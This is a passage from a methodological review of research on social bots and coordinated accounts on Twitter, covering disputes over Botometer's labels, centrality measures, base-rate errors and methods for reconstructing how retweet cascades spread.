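Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, dispute the bot labels themselves. They inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and didn't find a single social bot. Those accounts came from other studies, so the check doesn't show how many of the accounts flagged in Shao's data were bots, but Shao and colleagues relied on the same tool.

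Shao and colleagues also removed accounts from the retweet network one at a time, much as DeVerna and colleagues did later. Removing the most retweeted accounts had the largest effect, and these accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation, but it worked well for reducing retweets only after more than a tenth of the 630,368 accounts had been removed. The bots seem to have kept many obscure articles in circulation, while humans wrote most of the tweets that spread widely.

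### Telling effort from effect

A thousand retweets by bots show only that someone arranged for bots to retweet a post. The retweets may have made the post look popular, put it in front of the bots' followers or led Twitter's software to recommend it. They may also have had no effect, since an operator can program bots to retweet everything a politician posts, whether or not anyone reads the retweets.

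To find out whether people followed, a researcher could note when the bots first retweeted a post and how many human retweets it already had. The researcher would then look for similar posts that bots ignored, by the same author or one with a similar following, on a similar subject, and with as many human retweets at the same age. The effect is the difference in later human retweets:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{H}_{\text{promoted}} - \bar{H}_{\text{ignored}}$$

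Each *H̄* is the average number of human retweets after that moment, over the same length of time.

For example, suppose a post has 10 human retweets after half an hour, when 200 bots retweet it. By the next day another 40 people have retweeted it, bringing the total to 250. If similar posts without bots also had 10 human retweets after half an hour and gained 35 more by the next day, about 35 of the 40 later human retweets would probably have happened anyway, and the bots account for about five.

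The matching has to be good. Operators may promote posts that they expect to do well, for reasons that researchers can't see in the data, and then the comparison will exaggerate the bots' effect. If they mostly promote posts that are failing, the comparison will understate the effect. Choosing at random which posts the bots promote would solve this, but only someone who controls the bots can do that. The comparison would also miss people who saw the post because of the bots but didn't retweet it. To identify who saw it through a bot, a researcher would have to reconstruct its spread from one account to the next.

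### Accounts that work through replies

Counts of retweets received and retweets given both miss accounts that mainly reply to people. An account with few followers can still get a message in front of a particular person by replying to them. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017) describes an early case from January 2010, during a US Senate race in Massachusetts. Nine Twitter accounts, all created within 15 minutes, sent 929 tweets to 573 users in 138 minutes, and 96% of those users had been tweeting about the race in the hours before. Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but one of their messages had reached the journalist John Carney, who retweeted it with a surprised comment. A count of retweets would include Carney's retweet but not the tweets sent to the other 572 users.

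Other bots target well-known users. Shao and colleagues found that the accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention users with more followers than those mentioned by other accounts. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false story about illegal votes.

People don't often reply to bots. *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion* (2017) reports that, in data from 2016, bots exchanged replies mostly with other bots. By the time of *Down the bot hole*, bots were directing their replies at humans, but humans still replied to bots much less than they retweeted them. People may still have read the replies they didn't answer.

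Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, made the first large study of groups of accounts that flood someone's posts with replies. They used 43 sets of accounts that Twitter suspended for taking part in state-backed campaigns and published between 2018 and 2021. These accounts were coordinated, but people may have run many of them by hand. The accounts sent 17.9 million replies to 15.3 million tweets by outsiders. The team counted a tweet as attacked if it received at least five direct replies from these accounts, which left 96,041 tweets, fewer than 1% of those that received replies.

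The targets were mostly journalists, news organisations, officials and politicians, with a median of 22,540 followers. The typical attacked tweet received eight coordinated replies, and 54 tweets received more than 1,000 each. The campaign with the most targets was in Serbia. Its accounts posted supportive replies about President Aleksandar Vučić and flooded opposition politicians' posts with negative comments to make the opposition look unpopular.

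Retweet counts would barely show this. Pote and colleagues compared attacked tweets with later tweets by the same people that the campaigns had not replied to. The attacked tweets had more replies (a median of 31 versus 22) but slightly fewer retweets (75 versus 84). The campaign accounts' replies averaged 0.63 retweets each, twice as many as other people's replies to the same tweets. But the team couldn't tell whether outsiders had made those retweets, and in the Serbian campaign the accounts were mainly boosting one another.

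The team trained software to find such accounts from features such as how similar an account's replies were to other replies under the same tweet. When half of the accounts in the test belonged to a campaign, 93% of the software's flags were correct. In the real data, only 0.8% of the repliers belonged to a campaign. At that proportion, the software found 72% of the campaign accounts, and 70% of its flags were correct. The other 30% of flagged accounts would be ordinary users who had replied to a politician or a journalist.

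## Position in the retweet network, and errors in labelling bots

Some measures of position in the retweet network raise an account's score for the retweets it makes. A bot that only retweets other accounts can therefore rank near the top by position, even though it ranks last by retweets received. This is one reason why some researchers have placed bots among the most influential accounts in a conversation while others have found them well behind. Another is that the researchers did not count the same accounts as bots.

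### A network of six accounts

A retweet network has a point for each account and an arrow wherever one account retweeted another. The arrow usually runs from the retweeter to the author, and its weight can record how many times the retweeter retweeted that author. Some researchers draw the arrow the other way, to follow the flow of the post, which swaps the in-degree and out-degree defined below.

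Suppose a retweet network has eight arrows connecting a newspaper, a politician, a bot and three readers called Ann, Ben and Carl. Ann, Ben and the bot retweet the newspaper. The newspaper and the bot retweet the politician. Carl and the bot retweet Ben, and the bot also retweets Ann.

*In-degree* is the number of accounts that retweeted an account, and *out-degree* is the number of accounts it retweeted. The newspaper has an in-degree of 3 because three accounts retweeted it. The bot has an in-degree of 0 because no account retweeted it. Its out-degree is 4 because it retweeted four accounts, which anyone can write software to do. If the arrows carry weights, an account's weighted in-degree is the total number of retweets it received.

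*Betweenness* is higher for accounts that connect others. To calculate it, follow the arrows by the shortest route from each account to every other one, and count the routes that pass through the account in question:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. Carl's route to the politician runs through Ben and the newspaper, so it counts towards both their scores. No route runs through the bot, because no arrow leads to it.

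*Eigenvector centrality* gives an account a high score if the accounts it has links with also have high scores:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} x_j$$

The constant λ is whatever makes all the equations hold at once. The simplest version ignores the direction of the arrows.

*PageRank*, which Google's founders devised for web pages, applies a similar idea but keeps the direction:

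$$PR_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \text{ retweets } i} \frac{PR_j}{k_j}$$

*N* is the number of accounts, *kⱼ* is the out-degree of account *j*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each account divides its score among the accounts it retweets, and an account that retweets nobody divides its score among all *N* accounts.

| Account | In-degree | Out-degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Eigenvector (top = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
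| Newspaper | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Politician | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Bot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The politician has a higher PageRank than the newspaper despite having fewer retweeters, because the newspaper retweeted no one else and so passes its whole score to the politician. The bot ties with the newspaper for first place on eigenvector centrality, although nobody has retweeted it. Eigenvector centrality is calculated here without the direction of the links, so the four links the bot made count as much as links that other accounts made.

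### Bots among the top accounts

One team ranked accounts in three Twitter conversations from 2016, about the US presidential primaries, the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and the Turkish government's censorship of Twitter. The team identified bots with DeBot, which flags an account if the timing of more than 40 of its actions coincides with another account's within a set period. Flagged accounts held 36% of the top 50 places by eigenvector centrality in the primaries conversation and 30% in the Ukraine conversation, over a hundred times their share of users. In the Turkish conversation, no flagged account held a high place for long. The team concluded that bots had structural influence out of proportion to their numbers.

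Two years later, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, were much more sceptical about the influence of bots. They studied the Yellow Vests protests in France and Catalonia's 2017 referendum on independence from Spain. They trained their own classifier on public collections of labelled accounts and used it to sort users into three groups. "Bots" were accounts that behaved like bots and lacked Twitter's verified badge, which Twitter then gave to accounts of public interest. "Media" accounts behaved like bots but had the badge, and were mostly news organisations, journalists and public figures. Everyone else was "human".

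| | Three conversations, 2016 | González-Bailón and De Domenico |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 5 million | About 880,000 (France) and 630,000 (Catalonia) |
| Period | Four weeks each | Mid-November to late December 2018; mid-September to early October 2017 |
| Bot detector | DeBot, with more than 40 synchronised actions as the cut-off | Their own classifier |
| Accounts labelled as bots | 14,386, or 0.29% | About 4 in 10, all unverified |
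| Main measure | Bots' share of the top places on six centralities | Retweets received |
| Compared with | All other users | Verified media accounts and humans |

To see what chance would produce, González-Bailón and De Domenico shuffled the three labels among the accounts many times and recounted the retweets. Media accounts received far more retweets than accounts randomly given that label. Bots retweeted other accounts more than chance would predict, but weren't retweeted significantly more. When they controlled for numbers of followers, accounts followed and retweets made, media accounts still received far more retweets than the other two groups, and bots received slightly more than humans. The order was the same for individual posts.

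The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured centrality differently. The 2016 team defined eigenvector centrality by all of an account's direct and indirect links, so a bot could improve its position by retweeting, as the bot in the six-account network does. Bots did best on out-degree, holding seven of the top ten places in the primaries conversation. González-Bailón and De Domenico also found that bots retweeted heavily, but they did not count this as centrality.

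The comparisons also measure different things. Eighteen bots can rank in the top 50 while the typical bot gets no attention, and a study that compares whole groups would then find little influence from bots. It is also much harder for bots to outperform verified accounts than users overall, because most users receive few or no retweets.

The bot labels matter at least as much. DeBot labelled the account of The Hill, a political news site, as a bot, but not those of CNN or the Associated Press, probably because it had never assessed them. The 2016 team therefore counted a news organisation among its influential bots, whereas González-Bailón and De Domenico put automated news accounts in the group that did better than the bots. DeBot also treats every account it has not assessed as human, so 0.29% is a minimum.

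A classifier that calls 4 in 10 users bots probably labels too many users as bots. If many of those "bots" were people, the group would receive about as many retweets as people do, and its slight lead could come from the classifier picking out the more active people. The two researchers warn that such classifiers may perform worse on data unlike their training data.

They also tested whether bots distorted which news sources people saw. They ranked news outlets by the share of the online population that visited their websites, and again by retweets received. The two rankings barely agreed. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more humans retweeting them, and the difference in rank was unrelated to the proportion of retweeters that were bots. Counting only the bots would have wrongly suggested that they raised these outlets'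 rank.

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) had studied the same Catalan referendum in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*. They found that bots directed more of their interactions at the people who already attracted the most interactions from other humans. This is consistent with bots having a large out-degree and a small in-degree. It would also happen if the bots' software simply retweeted or answered whoever was popular, so the correlation doesn't show that bots made anyone popular. Stella and colleagues compared bots and humans by average PageRank. Schuchard and Crooks (2021) object in *Insights into elections* that PageRank puts accounts in order but has no meaningful average. The scores add up to 1 across the whole network, and a few accounts hold much of the total, so a group's average can depend on one or two members.

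Schuchard and Crooks compared measures and detectors on a single dataset, which removes most of the other differences between studies. They collected 43.5 million tweets that 3.2 million accounts posted in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They ran DeBot, Botometer and Bot-Hunter (from Carnegie Mellon University) on this data. For Botometer and Bot-Hunter, which score accounts from 0 to 1, they counted accounts scoring at least 0.8 as bots.

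Every detector found many more bots near the top of the rankings by out-degree or eigenvector centrality than by in-degree or PageRank. DeBot's bots held over 20% of the top 100 places by out-degree, and Botometer's bots did best on eigenvector centrality. But the detectors seldom flagged the same accounts. All three flagged only eight of the 254,492 accounts that at least one flagged. Bot-Hunter flagged only about 14% of the accounts that Botometer flagged, even though the strict cut-off should have left the clearest cases. No two detectors flagged the same account in any of the top-50 lists.

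The bots' high ranks come partly from how they were detected. DeBot looks for synchronised activity, which heavy automated retweeting easily produces, so the bots it finds naturally rank high on out-degree. Botometer's features include descriptions of an account's retweet network, which may also partly explain its bots' high ranks.

### From a bot score to a yes or no

Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, ran Bot-Hunter on 27 million accounts that tweeted about COVID-19 in March and April 2020, and counted those that scored above 0.5 as bots. Of the 50 accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality in the retweet network, 33 scored above 0.5. Only four of the top 50 in the mention network did, and three of those were Fox News (0.55), CBS News (0.56) and MSNBC (0.62).

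These broadcasters are not social bots in the usual sense. They post often, at regular hours and usually with a link, and Beskow and Carley say that many news accounts behave in a "bot-like" way. All three would count as human at 0.65, a stricter cut-off that Beskow and Carley sometimes used.

The 33 accounts in the retweet network are harder to judge. Many have names that declare support for Donald Trump, and a group of accounts that constantly retweet one another will raise each other's eigenvector scores, whether software or enthusiasts run them. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that political activists use "follow trains", in which people follow one another to gain followers quickly. They also point out that Botometer's public training data label some accounts as bots because they appear to have joined a follow train.

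Botometer has the same difficulty with cut-offs. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 from up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention the account. The tool's makers don't say what score separates bots from humans, so each researcher chooses a threshold. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites thresholds of 0.43 in a Pew Research Center study of links on Twitter and 0.76 in a study of German party followers. A third team used 0.25, but applied it to a different Botometer score, the "complete automation probability", which is calculated by assuming that 15% of accounts are bots.

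A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer humans and misses more bots. How much the wrong flags matter depends on how rare bots are. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 accounts, of which 1% are bots, and a detector that is wrong 5% of the time about both bots and humans. There are 1,000 bots, and the detector finds 950 of them. There are 99,000 humans, and it flags 4,950 of them. It has flagged 5,900 accounts in all, and 84% of these are people. The general formula is

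$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where *b* is the share of accounts that are bots, *s* is the share of bots that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of humans it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, here 16%. A researcher who took the labels at face value would report that 5.9% of the accounts were bots, nearly six times the true figure.

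Labelling errors also distort comparisons of influence. Suppose humans receive two retweets each on average, and the real bots receive none. The 5,900 flagged accounts would average about 1.7 retweets, because most of them are people, and the researcher would conclude that bots do almost as well as humans. If the 4,950 wrongly flagged people were unusually active and averaged six retweets each, with the average for all humans still two, the accounts labelled as bots would average nearly three times as many retweets as those labelled as human.

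Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that were mostly easy to identify as human or bot. They scored 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019: members of the German and US parliaments, self-declared bots, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, a share that earlier work had estimated for Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. For a mix of German politicians and bots, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

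The 59% figure implies that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of humans as bots. But if bots made up 1% of accounts instead of 15%, the same error rate would mean that only about one in 13 flagged accounts was a bot.

The scores also moved from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots were above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as were 7% of the German politicians but under 1% of the American ones. A study that scored accounts on one day could therefore label different accounts as bots if repeated a month later. Botometer scores an account's recent activity, so a researcher cannot find out what an account would have scored during an election two years earlier.

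Checking a detector by hand is useful only if the hand labels are sound. Beskow and Carley labelled 200 random accounts from their COVID-19 data and reported that 94% of Bot-Hunter's flags were correct. Their figures for precision, recall and accuracy fit together only if they had labelled about five out of six accounts as bots, an extraordinary share for a random sample of users. At that share, a detector that flagged every account would be right 83% of the time. The same figures imply that Bot-Hunter flagged about a quarter of the humans. If only 15% of accounts were bots, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about a third.

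### The argument over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought that Botometer could still be useful alongside careful checks by hand. Gallwitz and Kreil went much further and argued that the whole approach to counting bots is circular. A good classifier should call an account a bot when

$$p(\text{bot}) \cdot p(x \mid \text{bot}) > (1 - p(\text{bot})) \cdot p(x \mid \text{human})$$

Here *x* stands for the account's features, and *p*(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts. Applying the rule requires knowing that share, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a share, so a researcher who expects many bots will set a low threshold and label many accounts as bots.

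This is right for studies that count flagged accounts and stop there. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count:

$$b = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example above, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%, the true share. But when bots are rare, a small error in *f* changes the estimate a lot. If the researcher puts *f* at 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.4%. To use the formula, someone first has to label enough accounts from the same conversation by hand.

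Gallwitz and Kreil also had evidence that Botometer's results were unstable. In April 2018, with a threshold of 0.5, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the accounts had been added to its training data as examples of humans. That would correct the error only for Congress.

Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated the study of German party followers that had used the 0.76 threshold. The original researchers had reported that 9.9% of the followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8% in May 2019. They then picked 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts at regular intervals down the list and examined each account's posts, timing and conversations. They judged none to be a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, one of them from a woman asking Microsoft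 for help with her account. Another of the 109 accounts belonged to a local party branch that shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter.

Researchers studying tweets about vaccines shared a list of 197,971 accounts they had labelled as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 121 of these and found no sign of automation in 116. The other five, such as a Dutch feed of research jobs, were harmless. The list included doctors, a former director at the World Health Organization and the University of Nebraska's kidney division. A third team, studying arguments about masks, labelled 500 random accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29.

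Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the German party followers was zero. But finding none in 109 is consistent with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or roughly 7,000, being bots. Their inspection would miss bots that imitated people well and bots that Twitter had already suspended. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer had labelled human. They have strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts in these samples were people, but much weaker evidence that social bots barely exist.

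Botometer's makers have answered some of the criticism. Their website warned users that although it is "tempting to set some arbitrary threshold score", this is probably not the best way to read the results. The makers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts may have been partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The makers released a new version in 2020. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it is better overall but think it still has too little training data in languages other than English.

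*Social Bots* (2023), a guide from the Botometer team, comes closer to the critics' position. It advises researchers who need high accuracy to label a batch of bots and humans from the conversation they are studying and train their own classifier. When that is not feasible, it recommends an existing tool such as Botometer. It also acknowledges that some accounts mix automatic and manual behaviour to avoid detection. The dispute is now mostly about what to conclude from the many earlier studies whose researchers did neither the labelling nor the checking.

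### Detection after 2023

Most of those studies also depended on free or cheap access to Twitter's data. Botometer needed Twitter's data service, or API, to fetch each account's recent posts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) used Botometer's logs, which record 250.8 million requests about 99.2 million accounts from September 2020 to June 2023. Researchers and developers who checked accounts in bulk made 97.5% of the requests. After Elmas removed slower automated requests and repeats, the rest came to 1.18 million checks. The 17% of users who came back on another day made more than half of these.

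These checks reached a monthly record of 79,621 in January 2023. Then Twitter tightened access to its data, and checks fell to roughly 520 a day by June and to none by early July. The tool's makers brought it back in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies only past scores. Researchers cannot use it to score accounts opened after the shutdown or to find out whether older accounts have changed since.

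The logs also give an idea of what researchers lost. Of the 834,749 accounts that individuals checked, 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower, which users of the tool conventionally read as human, and 16.5% scored 0.8 or higher, which they read as a bot. That left more than half of the accounts in the middle, where the threshold decides the label. (Elon Musk's own account, which more people checked on a single day than any other, scored 0.30.)

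Elmas looked up 5,000 of the checked accounts in August 2026. X had suspended between 6.5% and 23.3% of them, depending on their score, and the rate was generally higher at higher scores. The score therefore helped somewhat to predict which accounts would be suspended. But even in the group with the highest rate, more than three quarters of the accounts had not been suspended, and X suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation.

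An account's recent posts may no longer be the best evidence of whether it is a bot. As Elmas notes, language models now make it very cheap to produce posts that sound human. Some recent research looks instead at an account's history, which is harder to fake, or at abrupt changes in its behaviour. Other researchers compare accounts to find groups that act together. Some Botometer users had been doing something similar by eye. The site let them say whether they thought an account was a bot, a human or a "cyborg", which is partly automated, and explain why. More than a quarter of the explanations for "cyborg" mentioned coordination with other accounts, which a tool that scores accounts one at a time would miss.

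Some researchers have still managed to collect posts from X since 2023, as Soufan did for the Hezbollah data with X's search function. Such a sample may be enough to rank accounts by engagement. But finding groups of accounts that act together requires the timing and targets of many accounts' posts and retweets, and gaps in the sample can hide the coordination.

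## Reconstructing how a post spread

Even a complete set of posts from X would not show where each retweeter came across a post, which is what a researcher most needs to know to judge an amplifier. The data link every retweet to the original author, so account D got no credit for the extra retweet it brought the politician. Twitter's developer guide *Tweet object* explains that a retweet of a retweet shows "only the original Tweet", not the retweet in between.

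Twitter introduced a button in 2009 to replace hand-copied retweets. Evan Williams, then the chief executive, complained in *why retweet works way it does* (2009) that copied retweets confused readers about who had written what, and that the credit became messy once someone retweeted a retweet. According to eWeek's *Twitter's Evan Williams Says Retweet Will Rescue Us From Retweetarrhea*, the button showed the original author's name and picture, with the retweeter named underneath. An engineer who worked on the button recalls in *Building the Retweet Button* that Twitter had to change how it stored tweets so that each retweet kept a reference to the original. This made clear who had written a post, but left outsiders with no record of who had passed it to whom.

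Researchers call a post together with all its retweets a *cascade*. Every cascade appears in Twitter's data as a star, with the author in the middle and a line to each retweeter. The real cascade may also be a star, if everyone saw the author's own post, but it may be a long chain or a branching tree. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, point out that Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads usually hide the path a post took in the same way, and that Facebook and Instagram give outsiders only total counts.

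The times of the retweets rule out some paths, but not many. The first retweeter must have got the post from the author. The second could have got it from the author or the first retweeter, the third from any of three accounts, and so on. A cascade of *n* posts, counting the original, can therefore have formed in

$$1 \times 2 \times \dots \times (n-1) = (n-1)!$$

ways. That is 24 for five posts and about 10¹⁵⁶ for a hundred.

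### Using follow links and timing

One way to correct the star, in which every retweet links directly to the original post, is to assume that people retweet posts shared by accounts they follow. For each retweeter, the researcher lists the followed accounts that had already posted or retweeted the post, and picks the most recent. Suppose a newspaper posts an article, a bot retweets it an hour later, and Ann retweets it after that. If she follows both the newspaper and the bot, the researcher records the bot as her source. If she follows neither, the researcher links her to no source, assuming she found the post through search or Twitter's list of trends.

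A well-known study of news on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, which found that false stories spread farther than true ones, used this kind of reconstruction. The method assumes that users see posts through accounts they follow, but DeVerna and colleagues report that half or more of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. Someone who follows five accounts that all retweeted the post may also have acted on the first retweet rather than the last.

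The platforms' private records would help, but they wouldn't fully establish how a post spread. Researchers at Facebook knew which posts people had clicked on. If someone clicked on a friend's share and then shared the original, the researchers counted the friend as the source, but they said they couldn't tell which friend to choose when the person had clicked on several. A later project with Facebook's owner, Meta, rebuilt about a billion cascades by recording whose share button each person had pressed. This record is accurate, but someone may learn of a post from one account and press the button under another.

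### Weighing every possible tree

Rizoiu and colleagues designed a method for the 2016 debate data that needs no follow links. Instead of choosing one source for each retweet, they gave every earlier post in the cascade a probability of being the source:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{f_i\, e^{-r(t_j - t_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{j-1} f_k\, e^{-r(t_j - t_k)}}$$

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that post *j* is a direct retweet of post *i*, *fᵢ* is the number of followers of the account behind post *i*, and the *t*s are the times of the posts. An account is more likely to be the source if it has many followers or posted recently. The constant *r* sets how fast a post's weight fades. The team chose 0.00068 after trying values on 20 real cascades. If the times are in seconds, the weight halves about every 17 minutes.

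For example, an author has 600 followers. A second account, with 100 followers, retweets the post 17 minutes later, and a third account retweets it some time after that. When the second account retweets, the author's weight has fallen from 600 to 300, and the second account's weight starts at 100. Both weights then fall at the same rate, so their ratio stays at three to one however long the third account waits. The third account therefore retweeted the author with probability 0.75 and the second account with probability 0.25.

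The next step is to work out how much each post influenced each later one, directly or through other accounts:

$$m_{ij} = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} m_{ik}\, p_{kj}^2 \qquad \text{with } m_{ii} = 1$$

The influence of a post is the sum of its *m* values over all later posts. The author's post is the only possible source for the second post, so its influence on that post is 1² = 1. Its influence on the third post is 0.75² = 0.5625 directly, plus 1 × 0.25² = 0.0625 through the second account. The author's total influence is therefore 1.625. The second account's influence is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the third account has none.

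Both retweets descend from the author's post however the third account found it, so one would expect the author's influence to be 2. The score is lower because of the squares. In their derivation, Rizoiu and colleagues weight each possible tree by its probability, then multiply every link in the tree by its probability again, although the link is certain within that tree. Without the squares, the author's influence is 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2 and the second account's is 0.25, which are the expected numbers of retweets that each post set off.

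| Account | Influence with squares | Influence without squares |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 1.625 | 2 |
| Second account | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Third account | 0 | 0 |

The gap can become very large in big cascades. If each retweet were equally likely to have come from any earlier post, an author with 1,000 retweets would have an influence of about 2.7 with the squares and 1,000 without them. Real cascades are seldom this even, and squaring lowers an author's influence much less when the author has far more followers than any retweeter.

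Ram, Kong and Rizoiu (2020), in *Birdspotter*, turned the method into a software package and printed the formula without the squares. Their appendix also counts each post's influence on itself, which adds 1 to every score. The main text of the 2018 paper leaves this 1 out, but the total in its appendix includes it. These differences matter when the result is a ratio. An account with a score of 0.5 is 2.5 times as influential as one with 0.2, but only 1.25 times as influential if both scores go up by 1. Neither paper compares the debate results under the different versions, so it is unclear how much the well-known debate ratio of 2.5 would change.

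Nobody has the real trees for real cascades, so Rizoiu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated cascades in an artificial network of 1,000 users, where they knew who had passed each post to whom. The correlation between their estimates and the true influence was 0.88. That is a good result, but it applies to posts that spread the way the simulated ones do.

### Bots in the 2016 debate

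Unlike a count of retweets received, this method gives accounts credit for retweeting. Account D, which only retweets, would therefore no longer automatically rank last. The actor Seth MacFarlane, who had 10.8 million followers, started no cascade in the debate data but ranked among the top 0.01% of users by influence. The formula assumes that many people who retweeted the same posts after him had seen them through his retweets.

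Rizoiu and colleagues counted as human the 499,822 users whose BotOrNot score was 0.2 or lower, and as bots the 17,561 users who scored 0.6 or higher. They put protected and suspended accounts in two small groups of their own. About three in five of the 1.45 million users belonged to none of these groups, so the comparison between bots and humans left them out. They chose 0.6 as the threshold for bots because they had checked 100 accounts with scores above 0.5 by hand and found several humans among them. They wanted to find highly automated accounts, and they accepted that some would belong to organisations.

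The average bot had 2.5 times the influence of the average human, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0025). But the comparison covers only the most bot-like 1.2% of users and the least bot-like third, leaving out everyone whose label would have been in doubt. The result also depends heavily on follower counts. Because the formula treats accounts with many followers as more likely sources, the few bots with very large followings could have raised the average even if nobody found a post through them.

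Pro-Republican bots were on average twice as influential as pro-Democrat bots. This result covers very few accounts, because only 435 bots favored one side's hashtags strongly enough for the team to classify them.

The team warned against claiming that software posing as people dominated political activity on Twitter. They noted that BotOrNot often flags accounts run by teams of people, that many highly influential users were pro-Democrat, and that most pro-Republican users had middling influence and were probably human. They added that their measure gives the expected influence of one user, not the combined influence of a group. The human group was 28 times as large as the bot group, and simply adding up the averages gives the humans about 11 times as much influence as the bots, although this ignores that bots posted more.

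### How much depends on the repair

DeVerna and colleagues set out to measure how far the choice of repair changes the results. They use the same two clues as Rizoiu and colleagues, followers and timing, but add them together instead of multiplying them:

$$p_{ij} = \gamma F_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\, T_{ij}$$

*F* is an account's share of the possible sources' combined followers. *T* is its share of their combined recency scores, where each source's score falls as a power of the time since it posted. The researcher chooses γ, the weight on followers, and α, the exponent that sets how strongly the score favors recent posts.

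Suppose the third account in the earlier example retweeted ten minutes after the second. With α set to 2, the probability that it retweeted the author is 0.67 if γ is 0.75, 0.49 if γ is 0.5, and 0.30 if γ is 0.25. Rizoiu and colleagues' formula gives 0.75. DeVerna and colleagues used all three values of γ, and the data don't show which is right.

They applied the method to 10,000 English-language Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and to 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They rebuilt each platform's retweet network 900 times, 100 for each of nine combinations of γ and α. Then they ranked accounts by the retweets each had set off and compared this ranking with the one from the star-shaped data. The rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky.

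Some of this disagreement was inevitable. At least nine in ten accounts in the Twitter sample had written none of the 10,000 original posts, so they all tied at zero in the star version, and any repair was bound to separate them. The changes at the top are more worrying. In one combination of settings, only about 10% of the accounts in the top 5% of one Twitter ranking were also in the top 5% of the other. Credit had moved from authors with many retweets to the accounts that passed on their posts.

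DeVerna and colleagues also rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades from the study of true and false news and compared them with the original versions, which used follow links. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, under a fifth of the links found in either version appeared in both. Two runs of the new method with the same settings also produced very different trees. The team doesn't claim that its method is more accurate than any other. The results are strong evidence that a ranking from star-shaped data is fragile, but they can't show which accounts actually passed the posts on.

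### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 British election

Rizoiu and colleagues studied how influential bots were on average, while Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) studied where a set of accounts sat in the retweet tree and whether other people depended on them. For *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, they collected tweets from the month before the UK general election of December 2019 and rebuilt the cascades from follow links and timing.

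The team looked for coordinated accounts, whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, rather than for bots. People can run coordinated accounts by hand. The team took the 1% of users who had shared the most retweets, compared which posts each pair of them had retweeted, and kept the most similar 1% of pairs. It gave extra weight to posts that few people had retweeted, since two accounts that share an obscure post are more suspicious than two that share a popular one. This test classed 1,192 accounts as coordinated, about 0.6% of the 205,277 that retweeted the posts in the study.

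The study covers 49,331 cascades. Each began with a post by an account that was not coordinated, and at least one coordinated account retweeted it. This sample suits a study of amplifiers, but it includes no cascades without coordinated accounts for comparison, so the study can't show whether coordinated retweets made a post spread further.

Coordinated accounts were closer to the post's author, an average of 1.26 steps away compared with 1.56 for other accounts (a direct retweet is one step). They also retweeted sooner, after an average of 259 minutes compared with 354. An average of 0.61 accounts retweeted directly from each coordinated account, compared with 0.53 for the others, and the difference came mostly from a few very successful accounts.

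The first two findings partly overlap because the repair itself tends to place fast accounts near the centre of the tree. An early retweeter has few earlier retweeters who could have been its source, so the repair will usually attach it directly to the author.

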